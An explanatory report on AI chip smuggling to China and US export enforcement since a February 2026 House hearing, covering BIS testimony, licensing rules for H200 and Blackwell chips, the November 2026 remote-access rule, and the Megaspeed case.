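# AI chip smuggling and US export enforcement since the February 2026 House hearing

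## What the officials said in February 2026

AI chip smuggling is the shipment of advanced processors, typically designed by the American company Nvidia, to buyers who may not lawfully receive them without the US government's permission. The US government is most worried about shipments to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, is responsible for stopping the smuggling. On 24 February 2026, David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told members of the House of Representatives that smuggling was going on and asked Congress for tougher penalties.

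Peters spoke to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee as the only witness listed in the hearing notice, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican, chaired the hearing. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

The witness, David Peters, had been in the post for only months. In *Prepared Statement of David Peters* (2025), written for the Senate committee that considered his nomination, he described serving eight years in the Marine Corps and later handling export cases as a federal prosecutor. The committee approved him 13 to 11 along party lines, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee, Advanced by Senate Panel, Commits to 'Vigorous' Enforcement* (2025). Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, called him "woefully unprepared for this role."

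Huizenga asked Peters about chip smuggling into China, citing a Reuters report from the night before that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chips. "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on," Peters replied, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Alper's report for Reuters quoted him in nearly the same words and added that he placed the problem "among our top enforcement priorities." Neither account says that he confirmed the DeepSeek story or estimated how many chips get through. His admission was not very surprising, since federal prosecutors in Texas and Florida had already charged people with smuggling AI chips.

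A second remark was garbled when IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026) reported that Peters told the subcommittee the risks to American technology had "never been higher". Peters (2026) wrote near the start of his written testimony that "the stakes of this mission have never been higher" and near the end that the risks to critical technologies "have never been more serious." IANS joined the subject of the second sentence to the ending of the first.

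The slip changes the meaning only a little, but the merged version sounds like a finding that some measured danger had reached a record. Peters offered no measurement, and he gave no count of diverted chips for 2026 or any earlier year. He had also used much the same phrase before he took the job, when he told the Senate in June 2025 that export enforcement had "never been more important". Officials talk this way when they ask for support, so the phrase is not evidence of a trend.

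### What an AI chip is and why the United States restricts it

An AI chip is a processor that splits a large calculation into simple multiplications and additions, which thousands of small arithmetic units perform at the same time. The central processor in an ordinary computer instead works quickly through a few streams of instructions. Training an AI model consists almost entirely of this simple arithmetic, repeated while software adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's output. Running the finished model requires more of the same arithmetic. The leading AI chips developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw images on a screen, so officials often use "GPU" and "AI chip" interchangeably.

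Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. Manufacturers usually mount them in servers first, so a smuggled shipment may be a pallet of servers rather than a box of chips. The two Nvidia generations that matter most here are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell, which the United States restricts more tightly.

BIS most recently gave its reasons for the restrictions in a November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 changed the official term.) BIS argues that large amounts of computing power allow a country to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

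Speakers at the hearing emphasized rivalry at least as much. Huizenga said that China would lose an "AI Arms Race" without American and allied technology (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Peters wrote that adversaries want to erase America's "economic and military preeminence."

The two reasons are usually given together, but they imply different tests for enforcement. If the aim is to keep the chips away from weapons laboratories, even a fairly small leak is a failure, because a laboratory may need only one well-equipped data centre. If the aim is to stay ahead in AI overall, success depends on how much of the total computing power available to Chinese developers comes from smuggled chips. An enforcement agency could fail the first test and pass the second, and nobody at the hearing told Peters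 which one he had to meet.

### The agency, the law and the licence

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. ECRA gives the Commerce Department power to control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and sets the maximum penalties for violations. BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. The EAR's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence.

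A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. Many goods don't need one. When the rules require one, a company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Sending a controlled chip without a required licence is a violation.

The EAR also apply outside the United States, covering "reexports" from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a single foreign country. A server can therefore leave Texas lawfully for a customer in Southeast Asia, and a violation can still occur when that customer sends it on to China. Officials call this diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to a user or country other than the permitted one, whether or not the original seller knew.

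BIS both grants export licences and pursues those who ship without them. Peters ran only the second part, Export Enforcement, which employs agents who investigate, analysts who look for suspicious trade, and a small number of export control officers posted abroad. These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as the exporter said. BIS can fine violators on its own authority, but they can be imprisoned only if the Justice Department prosecutes and a court convicts them.

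### What Peters acknowledged, what he reported and what he requested

News coverage mixed together statements that deserve different amounts of weight. Some of what Peters told the subcommittee was an admission against his own agency's interest. Besides agreeing that smuggling was happening, he wrote that BIS's resources were "spread thin" and that the volume and complexity of illicit trade "plainly outpace" them. He said violators exploit the agency's limited numbers by diverting more goods through more elaborate networks. This is more telling than the headline admission that smuggling was happening, because some smuggling occurs even under good enforcement, but here the head of enforcement was describing smugglers who had adjusted to the shortage of investigators. His statement also supported the case for more funding, and he made it to people who control the budget.

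Peters then listed results, including the arrests and indictments in Texas and Florida and three civil penalties. The largest penalty was $252 million, against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. He said his office had brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025, on funding of $87 million.

These results are real, but they have less to do with AI chips than the setting implied. The chip cases were indictments, which are accusations. None of the three fines was for smuggling AI chips. Applied Materials had exported manufacturing equipment, Cadence Design Systems had exported chip design tools, and Exyte Management had failed to prevent transfers inside a foreign country to companies on the Entity List. The $278 million covers everything the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) helps to police. The convictions BIS lists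 for that year include cases about guns sent to Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. The record shows that BIS could extract large sums from established companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. The testimony contains little about whether it could do the same to a reseller with a rented office and a new name every year.

He asked Congress for money and a higher legal maximum on fines. He also encouraged Congress to extend the time limit for bringing a case from five years to ten, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026), a note for exporters by the law firm Torres Trade Law.

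Reporters misreported the request about fines more often than any other. IANS opened its story with a warning that violators "would face tougher penalties". The written testimony uses the phrase "tougher penalties" once, in a sentence about what the committee could provide to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Peters could not have promised a higher maximum, because only Congress can raise it beyond adjustments for inflation. ECRA sets a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, according to a BIS notice on its penalty rules. Inflation adjustments had raised the first figure to about $374,000 by the time of the hearing.

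BIS decides which violations to charge and how close to the maximum penalty to go, so an official can promise severe penalties without any new law. In the Applied Materials case, BIS had already gone to the maximum, which helps explain why Peters wanted it raised.

He did write that the committee "should expect more criminal and civil enforcement" of the kind he had listed, and that companies should "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences." IANS reported a shorter version from the hearing room, "Follow the law or face the consequences." Later events can confirm or contradict this commitment, but it is loose, with no number of cases, no date and no specific mention of chips.

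### Where the members pressed

Keith Self, a Republican, suggested to Peters that the existing fines might not deter anyone. Peters agreed and proposed four times the value of the unlawful transaction as a starting point. But he did not want higher fines to discourage voluntary self-disclosure, in which companies report their own possible violations to BIS in return for a lower penalty. Huizenga complained that he was still waiting to learn the penalty for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer whose components Huawei had obtained in what he called "the worst violation of export controls in American history."

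Kamlager-Dove focused on capacity, saying in *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), published by her office, that BIS had been working with outdated computer systems and only 11 export control officers to carry out checks overseas. Peters answered that new funding would pay for more agents, analysts and officers. Members also asked about checks inside China, where visits depend on the cooperation of the Chinese authorities. Peters replied that he had "not yet seen evidence" of requests being held up for extended periods, but he accepted that a year's delay would not be reasonable.

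She also accused the administration of damaging enforcement in ways that money would not repair. She said it had gutted the BIS office that coordinated with foreign governments, ended regular training sessions for exporters and cancelled the agency's annual conference on compliance. These are an opponent's accusations, and she mixed them with others about presidential corruption that are much harder to assess. Still, she is right that such cuts would hurt enforcement, because diversion happens mostly outside the United States and BIS depends on foreign police, customs officers and honest sellers to notice it.

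In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to China, and the government formally approved the sales, with conditions, in January. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Kamlager-Dove asked Peters how many H200s had been approved for sale, and that Peters understood the answer to be none so far.

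Reuters and Bloomberg both reported this as meaning that none had been sold, which is slightly different, since a seller can hold a licence for months before anything ships. American caution was only one cause. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reports that Beijing had also told its own companies to pause their purchases. The situation had changed slightly by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the full committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

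The White House adviser David Sacks led the administration in arguing for the sales, on the grounds that a supply of American chips gives Huawei and other Chinese firms less incentive to catch up. Critics in both parties reply that China could divert chips bought for commercial use to its military. Kamlager-Dove raised a narrower objection, more relevant to enforcement, that other governments will not spend police time keeping chips from China while Washington licenses their sale there. Peters's office had no say in that policy but has to work under it. A shipment of H200s that would be legal with a licence is a crime without one if the exporter acts wilfully, and during an investigation the government can change which exports it will license.

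To enforce the rules, BIS must first establish that an export needed a licence and did not have one. Whether it needed one depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. Someone then has to discover, through an inspection, a tip or paperwork, that the chips were diverted, often through a third country. With that evidence, the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, BIS can seek a fine, or both can happen at once. The size of the fine depends heavily on the value of the transaction and cannot exceed the maximum, which Peters asked Congress to raise. Under the law as it stood in February, the government had five years from the violation to bring a case.

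## Deciding whether a chip export is illegal

Whether an AI chip export is illegal depends on what the chip can do, where it is going, who is buying it, who owns the buyer, what the buyer will use it for, and what the seller knew. An exporter is supposed to work through these questions in roughly that order before shipping, and an investigator works through them again afterwards. Nvidia sells the same processor lawfully across most of the world, so an inspector who finds an H200 in Singapore has learned very little about whether anyone broke the law.

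### The test

Whether the EAR control a chip depends on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform in a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion and has a TPP of about 36,000. Both are far above 4,800, where the strictest category starts. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into that category if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of silicon, because otherwise a manufacturer could sell the same computing power in smaller pieces. The EAR also control servers that contain these chips.

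A chip above the threshold needs a licence to go to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The EAR list the embargoed countries as Group D:5. A stopover does not change the destination, so a server that flies to Kuala Lumpur on its way to Shenzhen is legally an export to China.

The exporter then checks the buyer against the Entity List and finds out where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as a Chinese buyer. Even an acceptable buyer may have a forbidden purpose, such as weapons of mass destruction or work for Chinese military intelligence.

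Whether an export is illegal sometimes depends on what the seller knew. A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence commits a violation even if it made an honest mistake, and BIS can fine it. But when the licence requirement depends on how someone will later use the chip, the government has to show that the exporter knew about that use. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer it if the seller deliberately avoided finding out. Knowledge is still much harder to prove than the destination listed on a shipping form.

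### From the 2022 controls to licensed H200 sales

The first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022. They covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon produced two chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing speed but exchanged data more slowly. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange condition and added the density measure. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

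In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. On 8 December 2025, Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still needed a licence. BIS had applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect to be refused, but it now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 (15,832 and 4,800) qualifies, but the B200 (about 36,000 and 8,000) exceeds both limits.

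The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. A company may not ship more of a product to China and Macau than half the amount it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips, and the Chinese customer must screen its own users. The application must also list any remote users from China and seven other places.

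Most of these conditions protect American supply. The laboratory confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter declared, but its test doesn't show where the chip ends up. The customer screening and the list of remote users are more useful against diversion, although both depend heavily on what the buyer chooses to disclose.

Approvals came much faster than deliveries. On 24 February, less than six weeks into the new policy, Peters told the House subcommittee that he knew of no H200s going to China, Bloomberg Law reported. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. They reported in July that the department had since approved three more buyers of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. One was a unit of ZTE, a telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking US export rules.

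Kessler testified on 14 July that there had been "very few" shipments relative to the licences granted, but he gave no public count of the chips. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that he described a "very small quantity" reaching mainland China and Hong Kong. The first usable numbers came in August, when Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

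James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance under the US licences at up to 100,000 chips, which would mean that ByteDance and Tencent had taken about a tenth of theirs. He also reported that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, although BIS can choose to set a presumption aside.

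### Chinese subsidiaries and the guidance of May 2026

By the spring of 2026, exporters were asking BIS whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. The confusion came from how BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. For the most powerful chips, that rule had moved the 2023 requirement from its original section of the EAR into the new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements but left the text in place, so the 2023 requirement for those chips was now inside a provision that BIS had said it would not enforce.

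BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies had applied all along. The pause in enforcement covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, and this requirement predated the rule. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly warned in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

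Others thought BIS was repairing its own mistake. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) described the guidance as resolving an ambiguity that the rollback had created. A letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 17 July, went further and blamed the rollback for "loopholes" in the controls, one of them still open.

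BIS has the better argument about the text, since nothing it announced in May 2025 repealed the 2023 requirement. But prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted wilfully, and someone who sold chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in early 2026 can cite the announcement and BIS's acknowledgement that exporters had been asking what it meant. The ambiguity probably made violations much harder to punish, even though it did little to change what the law required. The guidance also allowed "bona fide" data centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", so chips that arrived during the confusion could mostly stay where they were.

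Putting a company on the Entity List traditionally did not restrict its subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities, so a listed company could keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. In September 2025 BIS issued a separate measure, the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. As part of a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, so it was not in force when Peters testified. The rule was to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension. Any exporter dealing with such an affiliate now has to check the current regulations first.

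The affiliates rule matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because a buyer with a Chinese parent needs a licence whether or not BIS has listed either company. It would matter for a joint venture in which, for example, a listed Chinese company owns half and a Malaysian company controls the rest. It would also reduce the number of names BIS has to add one at a time. Members of Congress were already complaining in July that the Entity List had stalled, according to Legis1's coverage of Kessler's hearing.

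### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule, which is a rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. It came into force on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, described a Commerce Department rushing to look tough after press reports that it had deliberately ignored smuggling. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such a thing.

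Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exemption favours American cloud companies over their Asian competitors. It also relies on American parents keeping better track of their chips, which is plausible for the largest firms but less so for a small reseller registered in Delaware.

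The other main change concerns computing that Chinese companies rent. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy a Blackwell server could therefore rent one in Malaysia and train the same model. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the new rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

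The rule still does not treat renting as an export. But exporters need a licence to ship chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Based on the figures above, the limit is 757 H200s or 333 B200s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster. BIS considers applications case by case, and the rule exempts recommendation systems like those online shops use. The licence requirement covers the movement or use of chips abroad, so it does not appear to apply when a Chinese company rents computing inside the United States.

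Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must count "linked" data centres together towards the limit, meaning those networked to share work and data as a single whole. Three sites that each rent 700 H200s to Chinese companies would stay under the limit if they were separate, but would be at nearly three times the limit if linked. An operator also needs a licence if it acquired its chips lawfully for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

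The exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company doesn't need a licence under that requirement to receive chips at its data centre in Malaysia, but it does need one if it will rent more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers.

BIS also tightened the rules for factories that make advanced chips to other companies' designs. The factories must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and designers in certain countries, or with parent companies there, now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption. The loophole that the July letter to Kessler described as still open was in this part of the regulations. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after deciding not to enforce it.

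### Four exports under the old rules and the new

| Export | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell server sent to China through Malaysia | Illegal without a licence, though an unsuspecting seller could lawfully make the first shipment | Illegal without a licence, and the first shipment usually needs one too |
| H200 sent to a licensed customer in China | Legal since January 2026 on the licence's terms | No change |
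| Advanced chip sold to a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary | Illegal without a licence since November 2023, though some exporters doubted it after May 2025 | Illegal without a licence, for two separate reasons |
| Chinese firm renting chips in another company's data centre abroad | Generally legal | The data centre needs a licence above 12,000,000 of TPP |

The November rule makes the most difference to investigators in the Malaysian case. Suppose a Texas company sold a Blackwell server to an independent Malaysian reseller, which sent it on to Shenzhen. The reseller broke the law under either set of rules. (US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing chips on.) Before November, the Texas company broke the law only if it knew or had reason to know where the server was going, and proving that usually takes messages, false paperwork or a cooperating witness. Now the company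 also needs a licence for Malaysia, and if it shipped without one, a customs record may be nearly all the evidence BIS needs for a fine.

The rule will not stop a smuggler who lies on the licence application, but the application gives the authorities a buyer and a place to check, and lying on it is a further offence.

Reselling a legally exported H200 can be illegal. If a customer in Shanghai passes its licensed chips to another company, the original licence does not cover the transfer. A Chinese company also cannot rely on the January policy to buy H200s from a warehouse in Singapore, because the policy covers only exports from the United States and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips already abroad.

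The exporter now needs a licence to ship to the subsidiary in Singapore because of both the chip's destination and the buyer's ownership. If the same Chinese company opened an office in Japan, which is not among the five countries, the exporter would still need a licence because of the office's ownership alone.

Rented computing is the only one of the four that the November rule clearly changed from a legal business into one that needs permission, and even in that case, its earlier legality is disputed. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about whether earlier arrangements had been legal. The older rules required a licence for chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent, so the government could argue that a data centre built around a single Chinese tenant had bought its chips for that tenant. That case would be hard to win against an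 operator that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice.

### Whether licensed sales help or hurt enforcement

Licensing could, in theory, reduce smuggling, because a company that can order H200s from Nvidia, with a warranty and technical support, has little reason to pay a smuggler extra for the same chip. Investigators would have fewer illegal buyers to find, and BIS would learn from the applications who wanted chips and where they planned to put them. The administration did not justify its policy with this argument. The preamble to the January rule does not mention smuggling, and BIS said in its announcement that the sales were meant to strengthen national security.

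The argument works only for chips that are available in sufficient numbers. Two deliveries of 10,000 H200s cannot have satisfied much of the demand from Chinese AI companies, and Beijing was also limiting purchases. Licensed H200s also don't meet the needs of a developer that wants Blackwell chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that no Blackwell chips had been sold to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

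Opponents mostly object to the sales themselves. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even small sales benefit China's AI industry and military. If that is right, a legal sale can do the same damage as a smuggled shipment, and a fall in smuggling would be a poor measure of success.

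In a letter released by Rep. Amo's office in January, members of Congress argued that the government's planned 25% share of H200 revenue was probably illegal, because ECRA forbids fees for export licences, and that it gave officials a reason to approve more sales than national security justified. In November The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. He was also responsible for stopping illegal exports, because he oversees Export Enforcement.

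Licensing also makes an H200 in a Chinese data centre weaker evidence of a crime. While BIS was approving none for China, finding one there strongly suggested that somebody had broken the law. Investigators now have to match the chip to a particular shipment and licence, which is possible with serial numbers but requires access and time. This difficulty arises even if licensed sales stay small, but licensing would reduce smuggling only if those sales became large. Given the volumes reported up to August, licensing had probably made enforcement slightly harder.

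Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from BIS. The AI Overwatch Act, later renamed the SI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and let lawmakers block exports of other advanced chips. According to the news site Forkast, Congress was advancing the bill last summer while the Commerce Department continued to license H200s. The ban would change little at first, since BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for Blackwell chips. But that presumption is only a policy, and BIS could reverse it as it did for the H200, with a rule that took effect on the day of publication and without public comment.

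## How chips are smuggled and how many

In most known cases of AI chip smuggling, a company outside China orders servers for a country where it may lawfully receive them, then sends them on to China or sells them to someone who does. Dmitri Alperovitch told a House committee in April that many recent prosecutions involved intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Alperovitch 2026, *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*).

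### The route from server maker to Chinese buyer

Smugglers need to buy chips through a company that sellers will accept. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described two methods in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Some smugglers use shell companies to buy small numbers of chips from resellers in several countries. Others set up a real cloud company, order in bulk from server makers and send part of the order to China. The cloud company is harder to catch because it can show inspectors working data centres.

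A bank may be the first to notice a shell company. Alperovitch described a Florida front company that prosecutors accused of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The defendants had received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. It is unusual for a small Florida company to receive that much money from China and spend it on servers for Southeast Asia.

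Nvidia often doesn't deal with the final buyer. Companies such as Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build servers with its chips and sell them to data centres directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). The server maker or its reseller is therefore in the best position to ask whether an order makes sense.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites the criminal case against a co-founder of Super Micro, in which a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A salesperson could have compared these figures before shipping anything, but this check is useless if the seller is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here.

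Nvidia inspects some large installations itself. One broker's $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, still lists all 2,400 chips as diverted.

Customs officers and freight companies in the transit country have the next chance to catch smuggled chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative non-profit C4ADS, used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the US price of one server with eight B200s. Shipments that small look like ordinary trade. Malaysia also had little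 reason to look for them until July 2025, when it introduced stricter controls of its own on AI chips.

The documents may also be false. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS. A packaged eight-chip server is about the size of a large suitcase and weighs close to 150 kilograms, so a freight handler could notice that it is too heavy to be either.

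The Information reported in December 2025 that smugglers had installed Blackwell servers in data centres abroad, waited for them to pass inspection, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised the account, which relied on unnamed sources. If the account is right, chips can still be smuggled after an inspection finds them all in place.

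Once the servers are in China, companies can sell them openly. Lawyers told the Financial Times that Chinese law allows companies to receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips as long as they pay the import tariffs (Wu and Olcott, 2025, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Distributors advertised servers on Chinese social media, and some let buyers test one before paying.

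Chinese officials see much of the trade in restricted chips and have no duty to stop it. The Chinese company Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with restricted chips to a subsidiary for $92 million, according to tax invoices reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Kondi found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, mostly for institutions with ties to the government and defence industry. The number is tiny, but such buyers worry people who want to keep chips out of weapons laboratories.

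### Megaspeed of Singapore

Megaspeed, a cloud company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. It emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times investigation. Its head, Alice Huang, was little known in the industry when she committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the following year.

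By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. These figures, which Thairath Online repeated from Bloomberg, come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under US licences by November 2026.

Megaspeed's rental business was generally legal at the time, provided that the company was not really Chinese, but there are reasons to suspect it was. Grunewald cites reports that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and that New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees and heard that most of its directors were based in China. Kondi traced a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent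 was headquartered there, every advanced chip Megaspeed received from November 2023 onwards would have needed a licence, including those that never left Malaysia.

The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed depends on chips that Nvidia could not find. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and located about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. According to Crypto News Navigator's account of a Bloomberg report, Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips in the data centres. An Nvidia official replied that the company had also inspected warehouses and had confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the numbers matched.

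Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses. Chips can wait in storage for space or power when a new data centre runs late. But 50,000 of these chips cost Megaspeed about $1.7 billion, and the company earns no rental income from them while they are in storage.

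Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that US authorities told reporters Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet customs records show that another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed that November. These may have been old orders that arrived late, or Megaspeed may have bought them from a server maker or broker that kept selling to it after Nvidia stopped.

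On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department described a purchase of that kind when it unsealed its first charges connected with Megaspeed, expanding the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips, some of them Blackwells. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang.

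No court has found that Megaspeed sent a chip to China, and the company categorically denies it. But one of its landlords in Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres, ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

### Estimates of how many chips get through

Peters gave the House no figure in February, so the available estimates come from journalists and research groups. These estimates are based on what sellers in China say and charge, cases in which prosecutors or reporters allege diversion, gaps in trade statistics, and online listings.

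The best-known estimate is from the Financial Times, which found that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in 2025. The newspaper based its estimate on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. Huizenga repeated the figure at the February 2026 hearing. One distributor, Gate of the Era, opened in February 2025 and, with its affiliates, sold nearly $400 million worth of the chips.

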